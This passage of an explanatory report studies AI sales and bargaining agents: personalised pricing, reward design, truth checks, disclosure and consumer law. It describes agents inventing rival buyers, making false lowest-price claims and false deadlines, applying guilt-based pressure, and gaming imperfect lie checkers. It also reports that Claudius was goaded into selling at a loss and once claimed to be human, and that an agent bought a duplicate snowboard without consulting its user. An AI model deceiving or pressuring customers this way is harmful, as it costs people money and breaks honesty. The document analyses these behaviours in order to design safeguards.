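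Now suppose that 80% of the $900 visitors ask whether they can collect the laptop today, but only 20% of the $700 visitors do. A visitor who asks has an 80% chance of being willing to pay $900, so the agent's expected profit from that visitor is $240 (0.8 × $300) at the higher price and $100 at the lower one. For a visitor who doesn't ask, the expected profits are $60 and $100. The agent should therefore quote $900 to people who ask about collection and $700 to everyone else. This is personalised pricing, even though no visitor has mentioned money, and it raises the average profit to $170 per visitor.

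Haggling lets the agent learn more. It can quote everyone $900 and come down to $700 for those who refuse, much as the seller in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* used flat refusals to find the buyer with the most to spend. But a customer who would pay $900 can also refuse and, if convincing, get the $700 price. The customers who pay $900 are then those who are willing to and either don't like to argue or don't know that they can. Two customers with the same income and need for a laptop can pay prices that differ by $200 because one is better at refusing.

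### Personal prices at ZipRecruiter

Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, measured how personalised pricing affects a company and its customers. They worked with ZipRecruiter, a website where employers advertise jobs. The customers were small businesses, and the company quoted them take-it-or-leave-it prices.

In September 2015, the researchers quoted 7,867 new customers a random monthly price between $19 and $399. Before seeing the price, each customer had filled in a form about the business and the job, with details such as state, type of work and whether it offered medical benefits. The researchers used these answers and the customers' decisions to build a statistical model that estimated how likely each kind of customer was to buy at each price. They then calculated the most profitable single price, $327, and the most profitable price for each customer,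 which ranged from $126 to $6,292.

The model predicted that personal prices would raise profit by 19% and reduce customers' total gains by 25%, compared with the single price of $327. An earlier version of the study, Dubé and Misra (2017), estimated that loss at 23%. Although 63% of customers would be offered a price below $327, the other customers would lose more in total than this group would gain.

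Personal prices look better for customers when compared with $327 than with the $99 ZipRecruiter was charging. All the calculated personal prices were higher than $99. Dubé and Misra reasonably argue that the company would eventually have discovered that its price was too low, and it did raise its standard price to $249 soon after the first experiment. But a customer who moved from $99 to a personal price of $277 would not have felt better off.

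The researchers then tested personal prices, capped at $499, on about 5,300 new small businesses. ZipRecruiter earned $41.59 per potential customer with personal prices and $37.79 with a flat price of $249. This 10% difference fell just short of statistical significance, but both results were close to the model's predictions.

### How personal prices fare by different standards of fairness

Personal prices are unfair if fairness means treating customers alike. Dubé and Misra point out that only a single price satisfies the "no envy" test, under which nobody would rather have someone else's deal. Hiding one piece of information from the pricing system may not help much, because other information can take its place. In the flight study, hiding users' financial details nearly eliminated the gap, but hiding their jobs instead increased Claude Opus 4.8's gap from $198 to $224. At ZipRecruiter,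 the customer's state affected the personal prices more than any other group of answers did. A shop that never records race could still set prices by location, which often correlates with race.

By contrast, the standard of dividing the surplus evenly favors personal pricing. Serving one more customer cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so its revenue approximates its gain. By the model's estimates, customers as a group received about 71% of the combined gains at the single price and 61% with personal prices. Personal pricing therefore brought the division closer to an even split, but it did so by leaving customers as a group with less. It also shrank the combined gains by about 12%.

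How the gains are divided among customers matters too. An ordinary average treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone, while other averages give more weight to people who gain little. Suppose two customers gain $10 and $190 at a single price, and $20 and $130 with personal prices. Personal prices lower the ordinary average from $100 to $75, but they raise the geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of the product, from $44 to $51. The harmonic mean gives still more weight to the smaller gain and rises from $19 to $35. Dubé and Misra's estimates follow the same pattern, with the ordinary average falling and the other two rising.

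| Average gain per potential customer | Single price of $327 | Personal prices | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | $95.22 | $71.41 | −25% |
| Geometric mean | $57.58 | $58.28 | +1% |
| Harmonic mean | $33.60 | $46.83 | +39% |

Someone who cares most about the customers with the least to gain could therefore prefer personal prices, even though customers lose overall. At ZipRecruiter, the customers who valued the service more tended to be larger, with about 20 employees compared with 10 for the others, but that doesn't necessarily mean they could better afford to lose money.

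Procedural fairness depends on how the seller got its information about the customer. ZipRecruiter's customers described their businesses so that the site could find them suitable candidates, and the site then used the same answers to set their prices. Priyanshu and colleagues object to this kind of reuse when an assistant reads a pension email and uses it to choose a flight. The objection seems just as strong when a shop's agent asks "What will you be using the laptop for?" and adjusts the price based on the answer. A customer who thinks the question is meant to help them choose a computer would probably answer differently if they knew it affected the price. Laws that require sellers to disclose personalized prices are partly a response to this problem.

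Sellers' worry about seeming unfair may protect customers more than one might expect. ZipRecruiter's managers chose the $499 maximum price partly to avoid ill will. In the model, the cap cut the gain in profit from 19% to 8% and the customers' loss from 25% to 2%. But most customers had no way of knowing that others paid a different price.

### Whether haggling helps poorer customers

The best argument for personal prices is that they let people buy who otherwise couldn't. At a single price of $900, half of the laptop shop's visitors leave without buying. CCIA, a technology industry association, argues that personalised pricing in practice looks like discounts for customers who have shown they are sensitive to price, and that these customers often have lower incomes. Haggling probably works the same way, because someone on a tight budget is more likely to refuse $900 and may have more time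 to look elsewhere.

The Sling, a publication on competition policy, replies that a customer who pays exactly their maximum is no better off than if they had bought nothing. This is true of the visitor who pays $700 for a laptop worth $700 to them. The objection is weaker against real pricing systems, which estimate each customer's maximum imprecisely. ZipRecruiter's customers kept most of the gains even with personal prices. The objection will matter more if agents that talk to customers learn to estimate those maximums more accurately than pricing systems can from a registration form.

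A more serious difficulty is that customers with low incomes don't necessarily have low reservation prices. A seller responds to what a customer would pay *there*, which depends on the customer's alternatives. In the Chicago tests, dealers asked for about $127 more from testers who revealed that they didn't own a car, and about $122 less from those who said they had visited other dealerships. Either difference could be due to chance, but both are consistent with this. A person without a car finds it harder to get to another showroom, and is also more likely to be poor.

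People who believe a price is fixed don't haggle, and in the experiments by Shen and Jin, people with lower socioeconomic status were the most inclined to treat an algorithm's price as well informed. Haggling therefore probably helps poorer customers who know they can bargain and can buy elsewhere. For other poorer customers, an openly advertised discount, like the ones cinemas give to pensioners and children, is more dependable because it takes no bargaining skill.

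## Safeguards built into bargaining agents

An advertised discount protects customers who don't haggle. A shop that wants to keep its bargaining agent has to build protection into the agent or the sale. Hardly anyone has tested the various safeguards on people spending their own money, so much of the case for and against them rests on arithmetic, simulations and experiments designed for other purposes.

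### A reward that counts the customer's gain

The Integrative Negotiation Agent's two price rewards rise with the price and ignore what the customer gains. Developers could add Nash's product of the two gains. For the laptop, scaled to run from 0 to 1, the extra term at a price *P* is

*N* = 4(*P* − 600)(900 − *P*) / 300²

It equals 1 at $750 and 0 at either side's limit. How much it changes the agent's behaviour depends on its weight, *w*.

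| Price | Two price rewards | Nash term | Total if *w* = 0.2 | Total if *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $700 | 0.494 | 0.889 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| $750 | 0.535 | 1 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| $850 | 0.625 | 0.556 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| $900 | 0.675 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With a weight *w* of 0.2 on the Nash term, the $850 deal scores higher than the $700 deal. The $850 deal scores 0.131 higher on the price rewards, and the $700 deal scores 0.333 higher on the Nash term before weighting. The $700 deal scores higher overall only when *w* exceeds 0.131 / 0.333, or about 0.39. No part of the original reward had a weight above 0.3.

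Even with a fairness weight of 0.39, the price with the highest score is about $775, which gives the customer 42% of the surplus. Larger weights move that price closer to $750, but it never gets there. With a weight below about 0.08, $900 still scores highest, so a company could truthfully announce that its agent's reward includes a fairness term without changing its prices.

The closest test on people is the experiment by Chawla and colleagues. Agents trained with a fair reward left people better off than agents trained with a selfish one, when both had trained against the same practice partner. But the players in that experiment were dividing items, so a good division could help both. In a price bargain, every extra dollar for the customer comes from the shop.

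The 900 in the formula, the customer's maximum price, is a harder problem. Developers can calculate the term in training because they assign each practice customer a maximum. Real customers don't announce theirs, so the agent has to infer it from the conversation. If the agent wrongly infers a maximum of $1,100, the Nash term peaks at $850. If the customer convincingly claims a maximum of $700, it peaks at $650, so customers who bluff well also benefit.

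Training an agent to split the surplus evenly teaches it to estimate what each customer would pay, and it needs the same estimate to charge as much as possible. A company that later sets *w* to zero would still have an agent with that skill. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* gives an example from the buyer's side. When the researchers gave a buyer's agent a score that included its share of the surplus, its private reasoning began to include guesses at the seller's cost, such as "closer to $400".

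Better rules can't remove this difficulty completely. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both sides keep their limits private and a worthwhile deal is possible but not certain, no trading rule can complete every worthwhile deal while keeping both sides honest and willing to take part without an outside subsidy. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) examines such impossibility results on trading floors and among AI agents, and concludes that they persist and "only their cost moves".

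A shop could settle for a reward based on facts it can observe, such as one that penalises prices above a rival's advertised $900, or large differences between the prices of identical laptops sold on the same day. Neither penalty would produce an even split, but both would avoid rewarding the agent for finding out how much each customer has to spend.

### A score based on people's preferences

Developers could also ask people which bargains they prefer and build the answers into the reward. MERIT, the score in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, does this for buyers' agents. It adds the buyer's share of the surplus, a measure of how far the price fell from the seller's opening price towards the seller's cost ("negotiation power"), and a measure of how closely the product matches what the buyer wanted.

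The weights come from 180 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They read pairs of conversations between models and chose the better one. The weights that best explained their choices were 1.01 for the share of the surplus, 0.88 for negotiation power and 1.10 for getting the right product. The resulting score separated preferred conversations from rejected ones better than profit alone did. It reached 0.80, compared with 0.68 for profit, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

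These preferences come from onlookers who neither bargained nor paid, and the score they shaped covers only the buyer's side. For the laptop, MERIT rises from 1.60 at $850 to 2.16 at $750 and 3 at $600, where the shop gains nothing. MERIT goes beyond profit by counting whether the buyer gets the right product, but it doesn't measure fairness between buyer and seller.

A shop might still add MERIT to its own agent's reward so that the agent gives some weight to the customer's side. But the negotiation-power term would then reward the agent for quoting an inflated price and cutting it. If the shop sells the laptop for $850, raising its opening price from $1,000 to $1,200 lifts the score from 1.60 to 1.79, although the customer pays the same.

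MERIT also has no term for honesty. In some test markets either side could misrepresent facts, and the researchers report that buyers there scored 0.10 higher on average and reached a deal 10.6 percentage points more often. Most of the rise in deals seems to come from markets with several products, where a buyer could switch to another item. With one product, permission to deceive raised the average score by only 0.07 and hardly changed how often buyers reached a deal. This is weak evidence that lying helps buyers, but a buyer who gets a lower price by lying still earns a higher score.

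### Checks on what the agent writes

Developers can penalise false statements if they have a way to detect them. Suppose the laptop agent earns one point for each dollar of the shop's profit. Inventing a rival buyer to get $850 instead of $750 then earns it 100 extra points. If a checker catches this lie 80% of the time, the penalty must exceed 125 points for lying to lower the agent's expected reward. If the checker catches it only 20% of the time, the penalty must exceed 500 points.

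Large penalties can also discourage true statements, because checkers flag some true statements as well as missing some false ones. With a penalty of 500 points and a false alarm on 5% of true statements, the agent loses 25 points on average for each true statement it makes. It would learn to leave out any fact that adds less than that to the sale, including facts the customer would have liked to know.

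Training a bargaining agent against an unreliable checker would probably favour the lies that the checker misses. This is more than a minor worry with existing checkers. The model that Akbulut and colleagues used to count manipulative tactics was often wrong on difficult examples. By contrast, the penalty that almost eliminated overspending by Liu and colleagues' buyer relied on comparing two numbers, which software can do without error.

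Many sales claims can be checked just as definitely, because the shop already has the facts. Before a message goes out, software could compare its claims with the stock list, the price history and any reservations. "Someone is coming at five to buy it" would fail because no reservation exists. "I can't go below $850" would fail because the shop's recorded minimum is $600, while "I'm offering it for $850" would pass.

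Forbidding an agent to lie about its lowest price could reveal that price. If the agent says "this is my lowest price" whenever that is true and changes the subject otherwise, customers will learn that a change of subject means there is room to haggle. The agent can avoid this by never discussing its minimum. The shop would still be at some disadvantage, because customers and their agents could continue to bluff.

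The software can't use records to check whether a rival honours its warranties promptly, so it would have to block such claims or require a source. A truth check also wouldn't catch an agent that warns customers about every alternative but never about its own product, because each warning can be accurate. That tactic was the one most strongly linked to people's choices in the book experiment. A developer could test for it by having the agent describe the same laptop once as the shop's own and once as a rival's, then comparing the warnings.

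*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally? (2026)* ran a pilot study of a simple layer that sat between negotiating models and checked whether their messages had the required form. Its clearest benefit was less variable results, and it did less for average efficiency than the researchers had expected. They note that this check uses few resources compared with another round of bargaining, but that catching subtler violations, such as an invented buyer in a correctly formatted message, would take a more elaborate and resource-intensive one.

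### Price rules outside the language model

Prices are easier to control than wording. The software can keep them in ordinary code, as Nibble reportedly does, so that customers cannot change them by arguing. Written instructions to a model are a poor substitute, as the AI shopkeeper Claudius shows. Anthropic reports that its own staff goaded an earlier version into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Even after Anthropic gave Claudius a newer model and revised instructions, journalists at The Wall Street Journal still got everything for free.

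According to To Vima's account of the newsroom experiment, Anthropic and Andon Labs, its partner in running the shop, explained that the conversation may have filled Claudius's context window. This window is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once, and when it fills, instructions given at the start compete with everything customers have written since. A minimum price set in code is not affected by the length of the conversation.

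Companies mostly use such rules to protect themselves, but the same code could protect customers. The shop's program could refuse any sale above the price on its website. It could also apply one range of discounts to everyone, which would limit how much the agent can charge a customer who seems rich or doesn't know they can haggle.

Code that chooses every offer works less well than code that only blocks bad ones. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* tested a method called OG-Narrator, which raises a buyer's offers in a straight line from 50% to 100% of its budget while a language model supplies the words. With a seller that lost patience quickly, one model closed 5.6% of single-product deals on this schedule and 89.3% when it chose its own offers. The fixed schedule did better in some markets with several products, but it can't respond to a seller who is about to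 leave, whereas an agent limited only by a price ceiling can.

### Telling customers that they face a machine

It is easy to make a bargaining agent disclose that it is a bot, but sellers have had reason to fear doing so. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo and colleagues, 2019) reports the loan-renewal trial that Choi and colleagues cite. More than 6,200 customers received scripted sales calls from either a person or a chatbot, assigned at random. When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start of the call cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7%.

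Luo and colleagues found that customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Prior experience with AI softened the effect. Such experience is far more common now than in 2019, so the 2019 figure is a poor guide to what a shop would see today. Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt studied whether trust and the type of service could prevent disclosure from driving customers away.

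Newer evidence is mixed. The Osaka players bargained readily with an AI, but they were taking part to earn money and couldn't end the conversation. The Chinese borrowers cooperated less with AI callers than with human ones. Neither experiment compared the same agent with and without disclosure, so neither directly updates the 2019 result.

The sales figures don't measure whether disclosure helped the customers. Some may have avoided a loan they didn't need, while others may have turned down a good one because they dislike machines. Luo and colleagues also found that sellers lose fewer sales if the chatbot waits until late in the call to disclose that it is a machine. But a customer who learns this after the sales pitch couldn't be on guard during it.

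Customers can know that they are bargaining with a machine without knowing what it is designed to achieve. Shen and Jin found that people trusted algorithms' prices, so disclosure could even strengthen an anchor. Labels about commercial interests may do little better, since they had no clear effect in the book experiment.

A more useful notice would tell customers that the agent works for the shop and that its first price is negotiable. None of these experiments tested that wording, but it would correct the costly belief that the price is fixed. The notice should be a permanent part of the chat window. According to Anthropic, Claudius once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, so a shop can't rely on a model to always disclose that it is an AI.

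### Proof of the rules an agent follows

A customer's own agent could make use of more detailed evidence. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) studies a theoretical market in which a seller and a buyer each give an agent a mandate, a set of fixed instructions that they can't override during the bargain. It examines whether the deal improves when the seller can prove which mandate its agent followed.

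Xie leaves the seller's costs out, so the surplus is the item's whole value to the buyer. The seller's agent estimates this value as *m*ₛ and promises to leave the buyer a share *η* of it. The buyer's agent estimates it as *m*_B and demands at least a share *σ*. They can trade only if

(1 − *η*) × *m*ₛ ≤ (1 − *σ*) × *m*_B

Suppose both mandates set the buyer's share at 15%. If the seller's agent estimates that a laptop is worth $1,000 to the customer, it offers the laptop for $850. If the customer's agent estimates the value at $900, it will pay at most $765. The agents follow the same fairness rule but can't agree on a price because their estimates differ, and proof that the seller kept its promise doesn't change that.

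Proof helps when the buyer's agent is suspicious rather than mistaken. In Xie's numerical example, an item is worth either a little or a lot to the buyer, and each agent has an imperfect clue about which. The seller can let its agent target buyers who seem likely to pay more, or limit it to a price that every buyer would accept. The buyer can demand a 25% share or settle for 5%. The table scales the item's value to $300 or $900. Xie gives the seller's payoffs, and the other figures follow from the same assumptions.

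| | No proof | Proof of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Share that the buyer's agent demands | 25% | 5% |
| Price if the seller's data suggest a high value | $620 | $331 |
| Price if they suggest a low value | $236 | $299 |
| Offers accepted | 76% | 100% |
| Seller's average revenue | $256 | $313 |
| Buyer's average gain | $140 | $167 |

Without proof, the seller targets, the buyer protects itself with a strict agent, and about a quarter of the possible deals fail. With proof, the seller targets less, the buyer uses a less strict agent, and all of the deals go through. Both sides gain on average, although buyers who seem to value the item less pay more than they would without proof. Counting both revenue and repeat business, the proof is worth up to about $73 per sale to the seller.

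The example shows that this can happen, not that it is likely. The buyer's change of mind depends on the cost of setting up a strict agent, including the good deals that such an agent wrongly rejects. Xie sets this cost at about $67 on the same scale. Below about $66, the buyer would stay strict even with proof, and above about $68, the buyer would never have been strict. The seller's restraint depends instead on future business from the same buyer. A shop that sells someone a laptop every few years has much less reason to hold back, and one that can reopen under a new name has even less.

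Xie separates evidence that an agent followed a restrained rule from evidence about the seller's data, which can raise prices. In Xie's example, a buyer's agent whose own clue suggests a high value estimates that the item is worth $776. If the seller proves that its data also point to a high value, the estimate rises to $827, and the most a strict agent will pay rises from $582 to $620. The evidence is genuine, but a buyer who would have bought anyway may simply pay more.

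Sellers decide which evidence to provide by weighing its cost against their own profit. They have no reason to count the time buyers save on checking or the harm from a higher price. Xie finds that sellers can therefore supply too little verification when it would protect buyers and too much when it helps justify high prices.

Even good proof covers only what someone wrote into the rule. A shop can prove that its program ignored a customer's address or kept to a published price limit, but not that the price leaves the customer a fifth of the laptop's true value, because nobody can observe that value. Gaps in the evidence also compound. If the evidence covers 90% of what matters about each of the mandate, the data and the program, then by Xie's simplest measure it covers 73% of the whole claim.

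### Audits, cancellations and a route to a person

A company can check its agent's behavior by examining the deals it makes. The company knows its minimum price and the agreed price, so it can calculate its own gain, but it doesn't know the most each customer would have paid. Dubé and Misra estimated this by varying prices at random. An auditor could also send in testers, as Ayres and Siegelman did at car dealerships, and assign each one a maximum price. The auditor could then calculate each tester's share of the surplus exactly.

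Software makes such tests cheap. A program could hold thousands of conversations with the shop's agent, using the same script each time and changing only the name or the neighbourhood. This would show whether the agent quotes different prices to different groups. The company would also need to examine actual sales, because a fixed script can't show how real customers respond or how their haggling differs.

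The audit needs many of those sales. If prices within each group have a standard deviation of $80, it needs about 250 deals per group for an 80% chance of detecting a $20 gap, and about 1,000 for a $10 gap. A small shop might take years to collect that many. The audit should also include conversations that ended without a sale. Two groups may pay the same average price because half of one group refused $850 and left.

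The audit can't replace checks during the conversation, because it comes too late for a customer who has already paid. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* argues for building verification into the rules by which agents exchange messages rather than relying on audits of the results. That makes sense for false statements, which appear in a single message. But checking one conversation can't reveal a price gap between two groups, because finding one requires comparing many deals.

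A cooling-off period gives the customer time to cancel, which helps most when the customer can learn something new about the deal in that time. A customer who paid $920 for a laptop may find the same one for $900 across the road the next day, but one who paid $850 is unlikely to discover the shop's minimum. Learning about the persuasion may not change many decisions either. It changed few in the book experiment, though little money was at stake there.

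The cancellation period could do more good in training. Suppose the agent earns its reward only after the customer's right to cancel has expired. An honest sale at $750 earns 150 points, and a dishonest one at $850 earns 250 points unless the customer cancels. Lying then earns less on average than honesty if more than 40% of deceived customers cancel. Cancellations are unlikely to reach that rate for a lie about a buyer who never arrives, which few customers would discover, but they might for a false claim about the laptop's battery.

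Some problems need a person with the authority to change the deal. That person must not have a bonus that depends on keeping it, since human advisers in the fund experiment also steered people to the worse fund when they stood to earn from it. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, asks whether someone harmed by many agents' dealings can reach anyone with such authority. He expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. If a customer's agent bargains with an agent on another company's platform, the customer could easily find that each company blames the other.

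A customer's agent also needs a way to consult its user. Asking about every offer would defeat the purpose of having an agent, but in Project Deal, an agent bought a duplicate snowboard because it never asked. Xie suggests that an agent should accept clearly good offers without asking, refuse anything over budget, and refer a case to a person only when the value in doubt exceeds the loss from waiting.

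### Loyalty to one side and fairness to the other

All of these designs leave open how hard an agent should bargain for the party it represents. Anthropic has sought advice from law firms on how lawyers protect a client's interests while taking account of a fair outcome, according to 凤凰网's summary of a Financial Times report from October 2026. The report relied on two unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment.

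One source said that Anthropic was working on "negotiation norms" for dealings between models. The company was weighing how often an agent should consult its user, and how to keep an agent sceptical of the other side's agent without making it paranoid. Another source described a signed document in which the user confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, compares the document to a power of attorney.

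A signed mandate would mainly protect the user and the agent's supplier. It could settle whether a customer had authorised an $880 purchase. It would help the shop only if it also contained rules about how to treat other parties and the shop could verify them, using a proof like Xie's. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by AI agents, already separates a user's signed authorisation from the payment. Xie points out that such records establish what someone authorised, but not whether the price is fair.

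The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers are one possible model for bargaining agents, though they demand less than the word "fairness" suggests. They forbid a lawyer to make a false statement of material fact to the other side, but ordinarily don't treat a claim about what settlement a party would accept as a statement of material fact. A sales agent that followed these rules could not invent a buyer, but it could falsely claim that $850 was its minimum price. The rules were also developed for a profession in which the other side often has a lawyer too. A customer using a shop's chat window has no one representing them, which is a reason to hold the shop's agent to a stricter standard.

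In some bargains, an agent may be able to consider the other side with little loss to its user. Colliander describes Anthropic's book swap, in which 201 employees took part. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also try to get everyone a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while switching from the cheapest model to Opus improved results by six times as much. But readers like different books, so an agent can often help another reader without hurting its own. That isn't possible when two agents haggle over the price of one laptop.

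Honesty and consideration are also limited safeguards when one model is much stronger than the other, because the stronger agent can show both and still get a much better price. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers compare agents with American stockbrokers, who must pass licensing exams and seek the best available price for their clients. The researchers suggest that agents may need similar certification, with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. That would set a minimum standard for the weaker side's agent.

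Another option is to make bargaining skill matter less. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers auctions as a fair way to allocate resources among AI agents. An auction with simple rules gives a clever agent fewer chances to exploit a weak one, but it needs several bidders. A customer buying one laptop from one shop could get much the same protection from a fixed price, but would give up any discount they might have won by haggling.

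## Consumer law on bluffing, pressure and personal prices

The bar association's rules tolerate bluffing between professionals who know they are negotiating. Consumer law instead assumes that a business is dealing with an ordinary person who may take its statements literally. It limits how the business's agent may get the customer to agree, but it does not require an even split of the surplus. In both the United States and the European Union, a shop may ask $900 for a laptop it would have sold for $600.

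### Three false sentences in a sales chat

Suppose the laptop shop's agent writes "This is my lowest price" when it could accept less, "Two other people want it" when nobody else does, and "This offer ends in ten minutes" when the customer could get the same price tomorrow.

An American customer who sues for fraud generally has to prove that the seller knowingly made a false statement of material fact to win the customer's agreement, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has to prove less. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller intended to mislead anyone. Customers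 can't sue under Section 5, but they can sue under similar laws in many states.

In the EU, the main law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It covers conduct before, during and after a sale and applies to any trader that targets EU consumers, according to the European Commission's proposal to replace it, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). An annex lists practices that are always illegal. Other misleading statements are illegal if they are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they otherwise wouldn't, including about the terms on which they buy. The directive can cover a single message to one person. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that a cable company had engaged in a commercial practice when it gave one customer a wrong date, even if by mistake.

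| Sentence | US fraud law | FTC Act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is my lowest price" | Usually tolerated | Depends on whether the customer expects haggling | Probably illegal if the customer would take it literally |
| "Two other people want it" | Can be fraud | Probably deceptive | Illegal if likely to affect the decision |
| "This offer ends in ten minutes" | Uncertain | Probably deceptive | Always illegal if meant to rush the customer |

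The clearest example of American law tolerating bluffing is *United States v. Weimert* (2016). A federal appeals court overturned the wire fraud convictions of a bank executive who had misled his employer and a buyer about each other's wishes in a property deal. The court reasoned that negotiators don't expect each other to be candid about their reservation prices (the worst price each would accept), so deception about them isn't material.

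Weimert, however, was dealing with businesses and faced a criminal charge. A customer who didn't open the chat to haggle has better grounds for taking "my lowest price" as a fact. The shop can't easily dismiss the phrase as harmless exaggeration, because it is a precise claim, unlike "the best deal in town".

The EU directive has no exception for haggling. Article 6 covers false information about the price or a specific price advantage, and a customer who knew that $850 wasn't the minimum might well have held out for $800. The shop's best defence is that an average consumer, whom EU law assumes to be reasonably observant, wouldn't believe a haggler's claim about a lowest price. That argument would be more convincing at a flea market than on a website where most prices are fixed.

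Claims about invented buyers are harder to defend anywhere. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), a landlord had told a tenant that someone else was offering $10,000 a year for the premises. The highest court in Massachusetts allowed the tenant to sue for deceit, because the existence of another offer is a fact and not just part of the landlord's bargaining position. The FTC's staff report *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light* (2022) also lists false claims of high demand among manipulative designs.

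In the EU, the annex bans materially inaccurate information about market conditions if the trader uses it to sell on worse terms than the market normally offers. An agent that invents two other buyers to sell the laptop for $920 might break this rule, since the rival charges $900. At $850 the rule would probably not apply, so a regulator would have to show under Article 6 that the lie was likely to affect the customer's decision.

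False deadlines are the easiest case to decide in Europe, because the annex bans falsely stating that a product or particular terms will be available only for a very limited time to get an immediate decision. Under the FTC's pricing guides, retailers should not advertise a "limited" offer that isn't limited. American fraud law is less clear, because a false deadline resembles a bluff about what the shop is willing to do, and the customer must show a loss. None of these rules outlaws a real deadline, such as an $850 offer that the shop's software withdraws after ten minutes and doesn't renew.

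### Pressure that contains no lie

The message about a customer's daughter starting college is manipulative but contains no false statement, so rules against deception don't help much. The EU directive also bans aggressive practices, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair a consumer's freedom of choice. One guilt-inducing sentence probably doesn't meet that test, but repeating it after every refusal might, especially if the agent knows that a bereavement or illness is affecting the customer's judgement.

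The directive's annex forbids a trader to tell consumers explicitly that the trader's job or livelihood will be at risk if they don't buy, even if this is true. People in the Osaka experiment accepted more of an AI's unequal offers when its earnings could go to a person, so this rule could block an effective emotional appeal.

These rules mostly bind only businesses. A student who uses FishBargain to sell one old bicycle isn't ordinarily a trader under EU law, but fraud and contract law still apply to the student. A company that offers such an agent may have duties of its own.

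### Why the EU's ban on manipulative AI rarely covers a bad price

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban in Article 5(1)(a) covers only systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Those techniques must materially distort a person's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead the person to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

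An agent that invents a rival buyer could meet every condition except the last, significant harm. The Act's recitals describe this as a sufficiently important adverse effect on someone's health or financial interests. If the customer pays $920 for the laptop instead of $900, the $20 loss is hard to call significant. A lie that pushes a family into a loan they can't afford would be a far stronger case.

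A regulator could argue that small losses add up, because the ban also covers harm to groups. An agent that takes $20 from each of 100,000 customers costs them $2 million in total. But the recitals also mention harm that accumulates over time, which better describes one customer who overpays every week than many who each overpay once. A regulator would be unwise to rely on this argument when the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers the lie and doesn't require significant harm.

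Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. It does not require deception, so it could apply to an agent that singles out people in debt, but it too requires significant harm. One example in the Commission's 2025 guidelines is targeting people in severe financial difficulty with predatory financial products.

The ban can apply even if nobody programmed the agent to manipulate. According to the guidelines, a system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or by gaming human feedback. An agent that learned to invent buyers because its reward counted only the price seems to fit this description, though the harm would still have to be significant for the ban to apply.

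### Duties to disclose that the agent is a machine

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but an ordinary sales chatbot isn't high-risk.

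The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. This rules out disclosing late in a sales call, which lost sellers fewer sales in the loan-renewal trial. The notice need not say that the agent works for the shop, that the price is negotiable or that the agent's reward rises with the price.

American rules on disclosing bots come largely from the states and apply in different situations. California's 2019 law prohibits using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase. Maine's 2025 law requires a notice when a reasonable consumer might believe that a chatbot is human. A shop that serves several states would find it simplest to label the agent as a bot everywhere.

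### Whether a haggled price is a personal price

Laws on personalised pricing are designed for a more typical case, in which a website uses someone's data to calculate the price it shows them. A haggled price is also individual, but the customer has helped to set it. Whether it counts as personalised pricing depends on the wording of each law and on what data the agent used.

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025, after a federal judge dismissed a challenge by retailers. A business that sets a price with an algorithm using a consumer's personal data must display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" in capitals. The Act covers offers as well as advertisements, and defines personal data to include anything reasonably linked to a specific consumer or device. Read literally, it could cover a budget that a customer types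 into a chat. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation. If a business can charge $50 more by hiding the personalisation, the maximum penalty deters it only if the state catches more than one violation in 20.

On 19 August 2026, the FTC proposed a national policy on personalised pricing, which it defines as using personal data to set prices according to what a company believes an individual is willing to spend. The FTC can't ban the practice in all circumstances, but it warns that hiding it may break existing law. The policy would also cover individual discounts and coupons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026), so a shop couldn't avoid it by showing everyone the same list price and personalising the discount. The public had until 25 September to comment, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment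 on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026).

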